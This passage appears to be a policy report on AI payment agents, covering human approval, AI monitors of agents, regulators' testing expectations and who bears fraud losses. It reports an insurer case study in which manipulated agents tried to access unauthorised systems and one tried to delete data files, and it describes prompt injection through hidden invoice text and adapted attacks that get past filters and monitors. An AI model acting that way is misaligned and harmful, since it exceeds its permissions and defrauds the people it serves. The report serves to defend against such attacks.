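Reviewing only high-value or unusual payments saves time and may help reviewers stay attentive. For agents that execute financial transactions, the FSB's June draft suggested human approval or dual authorisation above a certain value. It also suggested restricting agents' direct access to payment systems, so that a person has to execute the payment.

In the invoice case, requiring approval above a set amount would help only if that amount were low, because the agent pays only invoices of less than £1,000 and a fraudster who knows the threshold can keep each invoice below it. Requiring approval for any account the business has not paid before would work better. If the business pays 40 invoices a month and two are to new accounts, the owner has only two payments to check.

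Ordinary code should determine when approval is needed. The FSB lists a low confidence score as one possible reason for a person to step in. That may catch a confused agent, but a deceived agent can be confident that it is paying the right account.

The reviewer also needs facts that the attacker could not influence. When a payee's account number changes, the approval screen could show the number in the payment request beside the one the business last paid, taken from the bank's own records. The screen should also warn the reviewer that the numbers differ, because a changed digit is easy to miss.

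The owner can then confirm the new account through a separate channel, such as by calling the supplier on a number already on file, because a number printed on the invoice might belong to the fraudster. The call also protects against a fraudster who has taken over the supplier's real mailbox, whom checking the sender's email address would not detect. The call fails if someone has changed the phone number on file or if the person who answers is part of the fraud.

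Requiring two people to approve a payment helps most when they check different things. Suppose each reviewer misses 30% of false invoices. If their mistakes are independent, 9% of false invoices will get past both. If they look at the same misleading screen and make the same mistakes, 30% will get past both, so the second reviewer adds nothing. One reviewer could check the invoice while the other calls the supplier. A very small business may have only one person available, so it may have to rely on the call.

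A bank can also plant test cases among real ones and count how many its reviewers catch. Unlike approval rates, this gives direct evidence of whether reviewers are paying attention. If the invented bank added test cases equal to 1% of its daily cases, its reviewers would have about 58 more cases and five more hours of work a day. A reviewer who caught 40 of 50 test cases would have a detection rate of 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of 67% to 89%.

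The tests have to resemble real attacks. If every planted invoice had an obvious spelling mistake, reviewers would learn to look for spelling mistakes. The bank also has to make sure a planted payment cannot move money even if a reviewer approves it.

The owner would have a good chance of stopping the false invoice, with a few minutes' work, if a new account triggered a review, the review included a comparison from the bank's records, and the owner made a telephone call. These measures help much less when someone buys running shoes from a familiar shop, because the payee is genuine and the price is unremarkable. For that purchase, the approval screen would also need to show the cheaper pair, with stock information from a source the seller does not control.

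### How the FSB's guidance changed

The FSB (2026) published comments on its June draft from banking associations, AI firms and other groups. The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026), a trade body, broadly agreed with the draft's account of the risks but asked the FSB to keep its approach flexible and not to let the recommended practices and case studies become prescriptive rules. A fixed rule for human approval could work badly, since a value threshold that suits a large bank might be so high that it never applies to a small business's invoices.

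EthicAI's *Response to Consultation* raised a different concern, about a gap in what organisations attest to. The company provides independent assessments of AI, so it has a commercial interest in outside assessment, but the concern applies to human approval. A bank could truthfully attest that an analyst approves every new fraud rule even if the analyst had never rejected one.

The FSB's final guidance, published on 15 October, calls for more intensive human oversight of higher-risk uses and for clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). The guidance does not require a person to approve everything, so it is compatible with the argument about scale.

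The FSB also dropped its earlier suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees". It now warns that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. The comparison with employees could mislead a reviewer in the invoice case. After a few months of correct payments, an owner might reasonably trust a new bookkeeper to question a strange request. An agent's clean record gives less reassurance, because hidden text in one invoice may trigger behavior that no earlier invoice did.

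DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes a case study in which a large life insurer tested its agents and found that people could manipulate them into trying to access unauthorised systems. One agent also tried to delete data files during the tests. Deliberate attacks before deployment can reveal such weaknesses without relying on a reviewer to notice them in live use.

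### AI that monitors AI

If people cannot monitor every agent, other AI systems might do some of the monitoring. The June draft said that AI-in-the-loop oversight, with software raising alerts and people responding to them, might become warranted as firms use AI in more places. Monitoring might sometimes have to be continuous or done by AI. Firms and individuals would remain accountable even when machines did most of it.

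The Asian Banker read the FSB's draft as pointing banks towards using AI to monitor AI. It also wrote that the FSB favoured human-in-command oversight for agents because reviewing each decision does not scale. This goes a little beyond the draft, which says that human-in-command oversight suits highly autonomous systems but also recommends human approval for high-risk actions. According to The Asian Banker, the International Organization of Securities Commissions reported in May that some of its members were experimenting with using AI to assess other AI, which it calls "AI as a judge".

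The main objection is that the same input may deceive both systems. Suppose a false invoice has a 10% chance of deceiving the payment agent and a 20% chance of deceiving the monitor. If the two fail independently, the attack succeeds 2% of the time. If every invoice that deceives the agent also deceives the monitor, it succeeds 10% of the time, the same as without a monitor.

Some attacks that fool an agent are likely to fool its monitor too, because false factual claims deceived models from several companies. Simply choosing a monitor from another company may therefore not help. An imperfect monitor can still be useful, however. DRIFT, which uses a language model as a judge, made adapted attacks much less successful in AutoDojo's banking tests, although its fixed plan may account for much of that improvement.

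In its advice on testing AI performance, the FSB says comparing two systems is most helpful when they use different data sources or methods. A monitor for the invoice case could apply this principle by reading the payment request, supplier records and payment history, but not the invoice. The fraudster's wording could not influence it directly, and its input would show a £900 payment to an unfamiliar account for a supplier that had always used another one.

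Ordinary code could catch that mismatch more reliably. An AI monitor is better suited to patterns that are hard to define in advance, such as an agent opening more customer records than its task seems to require. But someone still has to investigate its alerts. If the monitor wrongly flagged 1% of the invented bank's 10,000 daily agent payments, it would produce 100 false alarms a day, enough work for about one more full-time reviewer.

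## What bank supervisors and industry standards expect

A bank can test its own agents by attacking them before a fraudster does, and a business can keep its supplier records where no agent can change them. Whether anyone can require them to take these steps depends on which supervisory and industry documents apply to them and how binding those documents are.

| Kind of document | What follows if a firm ignores it | Examples |
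|---|---|---|
| Binding law | A regulator can impose penalties or order changes | American banks' duty to operate safely and soundly, the Financial Conduct Authority's rules in the UK, the EU's DORA and AI Act |
| Supervisory guidance | No automatic penalty, though a supervisor may ask why | The American model-risk guidance, the UK's SS1/23, Singapore's AI risk guidelines, FINRA's oversight report |
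| Examiners' working paper | Nothing, because it is addressed to examiners | OCC Bulletin 2026-54, the American state supervisors' guide |
| Contractual industry standard | A card network or bank can charge fees or end the contract | PCI DSS, and EMVCo specifications that card networks adopt |

In the United States, the documents with the most to say about agents have the least force.

### The American guidance on model risk

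Model risk management is a bank's process for validating, monitoring and governing the models it relies on. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on it in 2011. On 17 April 2026 they and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced that guidance with a new version, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2 and the OCC calls Bulletin 2026-13.

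The OCC's bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. A fraud score is such an estimate, and American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* lists fraud detection among the uses the guidance covers. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". It also excludes simple arithmetic and any fixed rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them.

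These definitions divide up a bank's fraud screening in an odd way:

| Part of the screening system | Within the April guidance? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud-detection model | Yes | It turns payment data into a score |
| Screening agent | No | It is generative and agentic AI |
| Check of the payee against a fixed list | No | It is a deterministic rule |
| Fraud rule proposed by a screening agent | Probably not | It is a deterministic rule, unless a statistical theory underlies it |

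Excluding the payee list is reasonable, because anyone can read a short rule and see what it does. A rule that an agent proposes is harder to judge, because a fraudster may have helped write the case files it is based on. The guidance would not cover the agent, and probably not its rule either.

For the models it covers, the guidance discusses development, testing, validation, monitoring and governance. *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models* says validation should generally come before first use and be more rigorous for complex or important models. A bank with an urgent need can use a model before validating it if it adds other controls. The article overstates the guidance's force when it says the agencies "required" validation of models bought from vendors. The OCC writes that the guidance contains no enforceable standards and that a bank will not face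 supervisory criticism for departing from it. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

Even a bank that followed the guidance closely could miss a model's weakness to manipulation. The OCC's validation methods include outcomes analysis, which compares a model's estimates with what later happened. Lunghi and colleagues tested a random forest and a neural network on synthetic card data. The two models would have scored about the same in an outcomes analysis of past fraud, but only the neural network failed badly under attack.

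### Duties that remain for agents

Although the guidance excludes agents, Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC still expects banks to conduct all their activities safely, soundly and lawfully, whether or not the technology is new.

Other binding duties apply whatever technology a bank uses. American banks must run an anti-money-laundering programme and report suspicious activity, even if an agent drafts the reports. Federal security standards for customer information require banks to test their key controls regularly, but each bank decides what to test and how often based on its own risk assessment. If a bank buys its screening agent from a vendor, the three agencies' 2023 guidance on managing third parties also applies.

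None of these duties is specific to prompt injection. An examiner could still conclude that a bank acts unsafely if it lets an untested agent release payments, but would have to argue from a general duty rather than cite a specific rule the bank had broken.

The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* predicts that examiners will ask banks how they monitor and test their agents, and who challenges the results. It argues that banks must answer these questions, though the April guidance lets them choose how.

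### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November, less than seven months after it excluded agents from the model-risk guidance, the OCC issued Bulletin 2026-54, titled *Super Intelligence* (2026). The bulletin introduces a framework to help examiners evaluate banks' use of AI, including in payments and fraud detection. The OCC (2026) uses "super intelligence", or SI, for the technologies previously called AI, citing an executive order published in October.

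The framework is a working paper for examiners. It sets no new expectations for banks, and banks do not have to assess themselves against it. The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. For example, an agent that releases a fraudulent payment is an operational risk, and the bank should manage it as one.

The OCC groups the framework's sixteen components into six pillars. The last column lists questions an examiner might reasonably ask about a screening agent under each pillar.

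| Pillar | What it covers | Possible question about a screening agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system may do | Can the agent release a payment, or only recommend it? |
| Risk | The consequences of a wrong output or action | How many payments could one mistaken rule affect? |
| Control | Preventing unauthorised or unsafe actions | Can text in a payment reference change what the agent does? |
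| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable | Which manager answers for the alerts the agent closes? |
| Resilience | Detecting, containing and recovering from failures | Can analysts take over every alert if the bank switches the agent off? |
| Assurance | Evidence that the controls keep working | Has anyone tried to deceive the agent, and how often did it work? |

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, shows that the framework's wording is tentative. A bank "may" document what an agent is permitted to do, and human oversight "may" depend on how consequential and reversible the agent's actions are. Under cybersecurity, examiners may treat an agent's permissions and tools as part of the attack surface, the places where an attacker could try to get in. This part is the most relevant to deceived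 agents, because the harm a deceived agent can do depends on its permissions.

The testing component is similarly flexible. How much a bank should test, and how independent the testing should be, may depend on how important the use is. An examiner can therefore ask whether a bank has tested its screening agent against manipulation, but the framework doesn't require the bank to have done so.

### How the OCC ranks risk

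The framework includes an illustrative method for sorting AI uses into risk tiers. The OCC suggests classifying each use by its potential consequences, how much agency the bank has transferred to the system, and the degree of human oversight. Technical sophistication matters less. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents.

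Applied to the invented bank from earlier, these criteria separate three uses of the same language model:

- An agent that summarises alerts has little agency, and an analyst decides every case. Its errors matter only if they mislead the analyst.
- An agent that closes alerts has much more agency, and nobody reviews most of its decisions. Each mistake releases one payment.
- An agent that proposes fraud rules has little agency, because an analyst approves each rule. But the consequences of a mistake are large, since one rule can affect thousands of payments a day.

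Human oversight should not automatically lower a system's tier because, as in the third use, the analyst may rely on the same case files that misled the agent.

The three criteria also don't cover who can write the content an agent reads. Two agents might be able to close the same alerts under the same supervision, but one reads only amounts, times and account histories, while the other also reads letters that customers upload. The second is much more exposed to prompt injection, yet both would rank equally under the criteria. Morrison Foerster's summary has a longer list of factors, including data sensitivity, the scope of permissions and provenance. An examiner could interpret provenance to include text from outsiders, but a bank that used the word only for the origin of its models and data would overlook this difference in exposure.

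### State examiners and FINRA

The OCC supervises only banks with a federal charter. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). In September, the agencies' umbrella group published a guide with questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. Like the OCC's framework, the guide is a working paper and creates no duties for banks.

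The 79% is a share of banks, not of payments, and many state-supervised banks are small. The guide may therefore be most useful at banks below $30 billion, the level above which federal agencies expect their model-risk guidance to be most relevant. A small bank is also more likely to buy a screening agent than to build one, so its examiner may need to ask what tests the vendor has run.

FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms, discussed AI agents in its December 2025 oversight report, defining them as systems that can complete tasks autonomously on a user's behalf. The risks it listed include agents acting without human approval, exceeding the authority the user intended, and taking so many steps that their decisions are hard to trace. The second of these is close to the loss of integrity in the invoice case. The report adds no new rules, and its guidance is addressed to brokerage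 firms, so it applies to a payment agent only if such a firm deploys the agent or gives it access to customers' accounts.

### The United Kingdom

The UK's guidance on model risk is SS1/23, a supervisory statement from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. It took effect in May 2024 and applies to banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need, which excludes many smaller banks.

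SS1/23 defines a model more broadly than the American guidance does. Inputs and outputs can be qualitative as well as quantitative, so a system that reads case notes and recommends what to do can count as a model. SS1/23 also has no blanket exclusion for generative AI. A screening agent could therefore come under model risk management in London but not in New York, even within the same group. The UK bank would be expected to list the agent in its model inventory, classify the agent's risk and have it independently validated. That validation could include attacks on the agent, although SS1/23 does not legally require them.

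The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat customers, said in 2025 that it did not plan special rules for AI. It relies on existing rules, including the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to retail customers, and the senior managers regime, which makes named individuals responsible for particular parts of a firm.

The American Banker article asks whether banks could name the person accountable for each agent without first making a phone call. Under the senior managers regime, a UK bank should at least be able to name the senior manager responsible for the relevant business. It is less clear whether the Consumer Duty requires a bank to test its agents against manipulation. Published attacks make the harm easier to foresee, so a bank that had never tested an agent might find it hard to defend itself after a loss. But that depends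 on how the FCA would apply a general rule, and a bank can't know in advance how much testing would be enough.

### The European Union

Two binding EU laws are relevant. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 to banks, payment firms and many other financial companies. All but the smallest must test the systems that support their critical or important functions at least once a year. The law lists suitable tests, including vulnerability assessments, scenario-based tests and penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into a system. At least every three years, the most important firms must also undergo a larger exercise in which testers imitate real attackers on live systems.

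A screening agent that decides which payments a bank stops probably supports an important function, so DORA would require the bank to test it. But DORA doesn't specify testing for prompt injection, evasion or poisoning. A conventional security test that checked only whether an outsider could log in to the agent's server could miss that a payment reference changes the agent's decisions. The exercise held every three years is more promising, because its testers start from what real attackers do. It should therefore include attacks on screening agents if fraudsters begin to target them.

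The AI Act comes much closer to naming the attacks on fraud-detection models. It requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient to outsiders' attempts to change their outputs. Where appropriate, the protections must cover data poisoning and inputs designed to cause mistakes, including those used in evasion attacks.

But the Act does not list fraud detection as a high-risk use. It lists systems that assess people's creditworthiness, with an explicit exception for those that detect financial fraud. The exception makes sense if the main concern is that an AI system might unfairly deny someone a loan, but it also means the Act does not require fraud-detection systems to resist attack, even though criminals have an obvious reason to attack them. A bank that also used its fraud-detection model to judge creditworthiness could not rely on the exception for that use.

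Under the original Act, the duties for listed high-risk uses would apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest. The delay would make little difference to fraud screening, because the exception applies regardless of the date. Making purchases for a user is also not on the high-risk list.

The Act also covers the companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models, which may include the model an agent runs on. Since August 2025, these companies have had to test their models adversarially for systemic risks, such as large-scale harm to public safety. A model could pass those tests and still accept a false bank account number in an invoice.

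### Singapore

The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, proposed guidelines on AI risk in November 2025. Unlike the American model-risk guidance, the proposal explicitly includes generative AI and AI agents, and it applies to all financial institutions. Firms would keep an inventory of their AI uses and rate each one by its impact, complexity and how much the firm relies on it. Their controls would cover each system's whole life, including testing before deployment and monitoring afterwards.

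Reliance is a useful addition to the OCC's criteria. The bank in the Financial Stability Board's case study might consider its rule-writing agent well supervised because analysts approve each rule. A rating based on reliance would also reflect how many of the bank's rules the agent has helped write. The proposed guidelines would be supervisory guidance, not law.

### Card-industry standards

PCI DSS is a security standard for companies that store, process or transmit card data. An industry council founded by the major card networks publishes it, and the networks and banks enforce it through their contracts. The council published version 4.0.1 in June 2024.

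Several of its requirements apply to software that handles card data, whether or not it uses AI:

- An account used by software must have only the access it needs, and the company must review that access periodically.
- Merchants and payment providers must not keep a card's security code after the bank has approved the payment, even in encrypted form.
- The company must log access to card data.
- Specialists must carry out penetration tests at least once a year and after significant changes.

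The provider of a shopping agent could easily break the ban on keeping security codes by accident. If a customer types a card number and security code into a chat, the provider may keep both in its conversation logs. Six banks warned in September about agents that ask for card details, among other risks.

PCI DSS also requires developers to protect their own software against common attacks, including "injection" attacks, such as commands hidden in database queries and similar inputs. The standard's list of examples is open-ended, so an assessor could argue that it covers prompt injection. But the usual remedy is to separate commands from data, which a language model cannot reliably do. The council has also published guidance on using AI in payment environments, but it adds no requirements to the standard.

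EMVCo, which the major card networks own, writes technical specifications for card payments. One covers payment tokens and includes ways to limit where a token works. Another, 3-D Secure, lets the cardholder's bank check who is making an online purchase. EMVCo lets the networks decide whether to make its specifications compulsory.

These standards mainly protect card data from theft. In the running-shoe example, an agent could use a properly restricted token at the right shop, expose no card data and still buy the $160 pair because of a false claim. Every company involved could comply fully with PCI DSS and EMVCo's specifications.

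### A bank's own screening agent

Financial officials on opposite sides of the world raised two questions about AI agents on 16 November, according to PYMNTS's *Regulators Converge on Twin Compliance Challenges From AI Agents* (2026): how to keep firms accountable for the agents they deploy, and how a firm can tell whether a customer's agent has the authority to move money. A bank has much more control over its own agent than over a customer's, so supervisory and industry documents apply to the two very differently.

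Suppose a large American national bank uses a screening agent that reads alerts and can release payments. The agent accepts a forged letter about a house deposit as genuine and releases £20,000 from a British customer's account.

The April guidance covers the fraud-detection model that raised the alert but not the agent that closed it. The general duty to operate safely covers both. An OCC examiner could use the November framework to ask what the agent may do, who supervises it and how the bank tested it.

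The bank might answer that the agent agreed with its analysts on 95% of past cases, which measures accuracy but not resistance to manipulation. To measure resistance, the bank could have testers write 200 forged letters and count how many led the agent to release a payment. If none did, the bank could be 95% confident that letters of that kind succeed less than about 1.5% of the time. A fraudster who kept adapting the wording might succeed more often, so the testers would also need to revise their letters after failed attempts. An examiner can ask for such a result, but no American document sets a minimum number of tests or an acceptable attack success rate.

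In the EU, DORA would require the bank to test the agent if it supported an important function, though not necessarily in this way. In the UK, the bank would probably have the agent independently validated under SS1/23. PCI DSS would apply if the agent could see card numbers, and would require penetration tests of the systems that held them.

### A customer's payment agent

If an outside software company built the agent that makes the bank transfer in the invoice case, bank supervisors have authority over the bank but usually not over that company.

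If the bank were American, the OCC's framework would apply to the agent indirectly. According to Morrison Foerster, the framework's operational resilience component may cover outside agents that interact through a bank's channels. An examiner could ask whether the bank can recognise such agents, limit what they do and cut them off. These questions are sensible, especially since some American banks have already had to remove agents that were using customers' passwords. But the bank cannot test an agent it does not run, and it usually cannot see the text that deceived the agent.

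Model-risk guidance also applies indirectly, through the bank's fraud-detection model. A bank that monitors this model should notice if the model starts flagging many legitimate agent payments, but will take longer to discover missed frauds.

DORA requires banks to manage the technology companies they hire, including through contract terms. The company in the invoice case contracts with the customer, not the bank, so those provisions don't apply to it. DORA would apply to the company directly if it were a payment firm regulated in the EU. An agent that holds or moves customers' money therefore has a different status under DORA from one that only fills in a payment form, even though the same false invoice could deceive either.

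PCI DSS and EMVCo's specifications do not apply to the transfer because it does not use a card. If the agent paid by card, PCI DSS could apply to its provider, but the card networks would need a contract with the provider, directly or through another company, to enforce it. A provider whose agent types the customer's card number into shops' websites may have no such contract.

The table shows what each document would cover if its country's rules applied. "Through the bank" means supervisors can examine how the bank deals with the agent but not the agent itself.

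| Document | Bank's own screening agent | Customer's outside payment agent | Binding duty to test AI for manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2 / OCC 2026-13 (guidance) | No | Through the bank's fraud-detection model | None |
| OCC 2026-54 (working paper) | Yes | Through the bank | None |
| State supervisors' guide (working paper) | Yes, at state-supervised banks | At most through the bank | None |
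| FINRA report (guidance) | Brokerage firms only | Brokerage firms only | None |
| SS1/23 (guidance) | Probably, at banks within its scope | Through the bank's fraud-detection model | None |
| FCA rules (law) | Yes | Through the bank | Nothing specific |
| DORA (law) | Yes | Only if the provider is a regulated financial firm | General security testing |
| AI Act (law) | Not as a high-risk system | Not as a high-risk system | Only for high-risk systems and the most powerful models |
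| Singapore's proposed guidelines (guidance) | Yes | At most through the bank | None |
| PCI DSS (contract) | If it handles card data | If it handles card data and a contract applies | General penetration testing |
| EMVCo specifications (contract) | No | For card payments that use them | None |

No document in the table expressly requires testing either agent against the attack that deceived it. DORA and PCI DSS come closest, because both require security tests that a tester could choose to extend to prompt injection.

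### The case for flexible guidance

One argument for flexible guidance is that attacks change quickly. In AutoDojo's banking tests, the PIGuard filter stopped every fixed attack but not the adapted ones. If a regulator had required agents to pass the fixed test, a bank could have installed the filter, passed and remained exposed to adapted attacks. The OCC calls its framework a "living document" and plans to update it regularly, which is much easier with a working paper than with a formal rule.

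A small bank whose agent drafts summaries for two analysts also needs less extensive testing than a bank whose agent releases thousands of payments. Detailed rules might deter the small bank from using an agent, even one that would help it catch more fraud. The American Banker article accepts part of this argument, saying that rigidly applying the 2011 guidance to language models was slowing careful deployment and that removing the guidance made sense. The American Bankers Association, a trade body whose members would bear the cost of stricter rules, also welcomed the change.

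Examiners may not need new rules. Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that federal guidance did not set rules for banks' use of AI, but that examiners already have tools to make sure these systems operate safely. The OCC's framework, published six weeks later, similarly builds on existing controls for models, technology and compliance.

### The case that it leaves a gap

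The American Banker article criticizes the agencies for removing agents from the old framework without creating a new one for them. Under the 2011 guidance, each model had an owner, an independent validator and performance thresholds. These are harder to assign for a group of agents, because one agent's output becomes another's input and an error can spread before anyone notices it. The OCC's November framework partly addresses this by directing examiners to consider accountability and testing, but it sets no standard that banks must meet.

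Some of the article's evidence is weaker than its argument. It reports that a single compromised agent corrupted 87% of later decisions within four hours, but doesn't describe the system, so the figure can't be applied to a bank. It also cites a Deloitte survey in which nearly three quarters of companies planned to deploy autonomous agents within two years, but only 21% had a mature way of governing them. The survey wasn't limited to banks, which may be better prepared because examiners already visit them.

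The article also notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, found the 2011 guidance to be a rule under the Congressional Review Act, and takes this to mean that guidance can carry full supervisory expectations whatever its label. But the Act defines a rule broadly to decide what agencies must send to Congress, and a document can meet that definition without being enforceable against banks. The 2026 guidance, unlike its predecessor, also promises that departures from it will not lead to criticism.

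That promise matters more because examiners can't easily criticise unsafe practices in other ways. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that federal regulators have recently raised the bar for issuing and escalating supervisory criticism. The Senate Banking Committee's senior Democrat has urged them to drop those policies, warning that the policies could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI risks. An examiner who finds an untested screening agent may therefore be able to question the bank about it but have little power to require a test before the bank suffers a loss.

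Commercial pressure might fill part of the gap. The American Banker article reports that insurers can now exclude generative AI from standard liability policies, and that software vendors often cap their liability at a year's fees. A bank that bears more of its own losses has more reason to test its agents. The pressure is weaker when the customer bears the loss, or when the bank doesn't know its agent is vulnerable.

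The strongest argument for flexibility is against prescribing test methods, which still leaves room to require testing. A regulator could require a bank to have skilled people attack any agent that can release payments or change fraud rules, to repeat the exercise after major changes, and to show examiners the results. The bank would choose the attacks and update them as attack methods changed. A small bank whose agent only writes summaries would be exempt.

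A duty of this kind would still not cover a customer's outside agent. For card payments, the networks could fill that gap through their contracts. Visa already approves agents for its Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard registers them for Agent Pay, so either network could make resistance to manipulation a condition of joining. An agent that pays invoices by bank transfer, or that logs in with its owner's password, needs neither network's approval.

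## Who bears the loss when a deceived agent pays

When a deceived agent pays a fraudster who then disappears, the loss falls on the customer, a bank, the merchant or the company that provides the agent. Payment law usually decides which by asking whether the customer authorised the payment. It relies on three related terms:

- **Authentication** is the bank's check that an instruction came with the customer's credentials, such as a password or fingerprint.
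- **Consent** is the payer's agreement to a payment, given in a form that the payer and the bank have agreed on.
- **Authorisation** is the legal status a payment has if the payer consented to it.

A payment can pass authentication without being authorised, as happens when a thief uses a stolen password.

| Fraud | Did the payment pass authentication? | Did the customer consent? |
|---|---|---|
| A thief uses a stolen password | Yes | No |
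| A fraudster persuades the customer to pay | Yes | Yes, because of a lie |
| A fraudster deceives the customer's agent | Yes | To payments of this kind, but perhaps not to this payee |

The law is settled on the first two frauds. The third is hard to classify because the customer did authorize the agent, and the dispute is about how far that authority went.

### Whether the owner authorised the false invoice

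Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payer can consent in advance to a series of payments, so the owner in the invoice case did not have to approve each one. If a payment is unauthorised, the bank must normally refund it by the end of the next business day. Both sides could make a reasonable argument about a false £900 invoice:

| | The payment was authorised | The payment was unauthorised |
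|---|---|---|
| First premise | A payer can consent in advance to a series of payments | The same |
| Second premise | The owner consented to any invoice payment under £1,000 that the agent chose to make | The owner consented only to payments to existing suppliers at their verified accounts |
| Third premise | The agent paid a £900 invoice through the agreed channel | The money went to an account that no supplier had given |
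| Conclusion | The bank owes no refund under these rules | The bank must refund £900 |

The arguments differ on the second premise, where RUSI finds the rules unclear. The answer may depend on what the owner agreed to when setting up the agent. A mandate with a payee list would be good evidence for the narrower consent. An owner who only shared a password and set a spending limit would have little evidence for it.

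The bank can point out that it received a properly authenticated instruction and could not see a limit that existed only between the owner and the agent. Under the regulations, though, a record that someone used the customer's credentials does not by itself prove that the customer authorised the payment. Even if the payment was unauthorised, the bank might refuse a refund on the grounds that the owner was grossly negligent in giving the agent the password.

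### Whether deceiving software counts as deceiving the payer

If the payment was authorised, the owner can still try to claim reimbursement. Since October 2024, UK payment firms have had to reimburse most victims of authorised push payment fraud. The scheme covers consumers, small charities and microenterprises (businesses with fewer than ten staff and a low turnover). It applies to transfers within the UK but not to card payments.

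The customer's bank reimburses the victim and recovers half from the bank that received the money. According to Freshfields' *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026), a law firm's briefing, the cap on reimbursement is £85,000. A business that lost £100,000 could recover at most £85,000, with each bank bearing £42,500. The customer's bank may deduct an excess of up to £100 from a claim.

The scheme applies where a fraudster uses dishonest conduct to "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer" into sending money to someone they did not intend to pay. "Consumer" here includes microenterprises, so the business qualifies. The open question is whether anyone deceived it:

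| | The scheme does not apply | The scheme applies |
|---|---|---|
| First premise | The fraudster must have deceived the customer | The same |
| Second premise | The owner never read the hidden text and believed nothing false because of it | A business can be deceived through whoever handles its payments |
| Third premise | The agent is software, not the customer | The agent handled this payment, and the fraudster's text made it pay the wrong account |
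| Conclusion | The owner bears the loss | The two banks share the loss |

The argument for reimbursement relies on an analogy with employees. If a bookkeeper falls for a false invoice, the business has been deceived even if its owner never saw the invoice. But the law has long treated an employee's acts and knowledge as the employer's, and no UK rule does the same for software.

Reimbursement fits the scheme's purpose better, because the fraud, the victim and the two banks are the same whether a person or a program reads the invoice. But the scheme's wording is harder to extend to payments made by agents. Freshfields treats the scheme only as an analogy for how regulators might allocate losses from agents.

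| Legal outcome for a £900 invoice | Owner recovers | Owner's bank bears | Fraudster's bank bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised payment | £900 | £900 | £0 |
| Authorised push payment fraud, with a £100 excess | £800 | £400 | £400 |
| Neither | £0 | £0 | £0 |

The third outcome is possible because a bank could argue both that the owner authorised the payment and that nobody deceived the owner. RUSI places such payments in a "regulatory grey area" between the two protections. The bank could reconcile its arguments by saying that the owner personally consented in advance. Otherwise they seem to conflict, because the first would treat the agent's choice as the owner's, while the second treats the agent's mistake as the agent's alone.

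The reimbursement scheme has its own exception for gross negligence, which may apply when a customer ignores a bank's specific warning. It is unclear whether customers have ignored a warning that their agent dismissed and they never saw.

A more distant possibility is that the bank would be liable under English common law. In *Philipp v Barclays Bank* (2023), the UK Supreme Court held that a bank must normally carry out a customer's own instruction. But if the instruction comes from the customer's agent, and the bank has reasonable grounds to believe the agent is defrauding the customer, the bank must make inquiries first. This rule developed in cases about dishonest people, such as a director stealing from their company. A court would have to extend it to cover a program that someone had deceived, and the bank might not know that a program was involved.

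### Strong customer authentication in the EU

EU rules on how customers approve payments are meant to prevent some of these disputes. Under the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), banks must generally apply strong customer authentication when a payer starts an electronic payment. This requires at least two of three things: something the customer knows, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone; and something they are, such as a fingerprint. The UK kept similar rules after leaving the EU.

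For online payments, the bank must also link the customer's approval to a specific amount and payee. The bank shows both to the customer, and the resulting code works only for that payment. If malware changes the account number after the customer approves, the code becomes invalid.

This linking alone would not stop the false invoice. The agent asks to pay the fraudster's account from the start, so the code would correctly match that account. The owner would have to notice the unfamiliar account number on the approval screen.

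The rules fit an absent user badly. Someone who asks an agent to buy shoes overnight if the price falls does not yet know the exact amount, and may not know the shop. An AP2 open mandate sets a maximum and can list several payees, which is less specific than the linking rule requires. Some exemptions may help:

- **Trusted payees.** A customer can ask their bank to keep a list of trusted payees, and uses strong authentication to create or change it. The bank can then let payments to those payees through without further approval. This suits the invoice case well, because an agent could not add the fraudster's account without the owner.
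- **Repeated payments.** A series of payments of the same amount to the same payee needs strong authentication only at the start. This works for rent but not for invoices that vary.
- **Small payments.** A bank can exempt online payments of up to €30, subject to limits on their number or total. This would cover a cheap purchase but not a $199 pair of sneakers.

Banks can choose whether to use these exemptions. Freshfields suggests another approach, in which the customer authenticates once and the agent receives a token that works only for a limited time and purpose. It adds that no current rule explicitly provides for authentication started by something other than a person, so firms may need to ask regulators whether such a token complies.

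In November 2025, the European Parliament and the Council of the EU provisionally agreed on a Payment Services Regulation that will replace much of PSD2. It then needed formal adoption and a transition period of more than a year, so PSD2 still governs payments made in late 2026. Under the agreement, a bank must refund a customer if a fraudster posing as that bank tricks them into approving a payment. The false invoice impersonates a supplier rather than the bank, so this rule would not require a refund.

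### Regulation E in the United States

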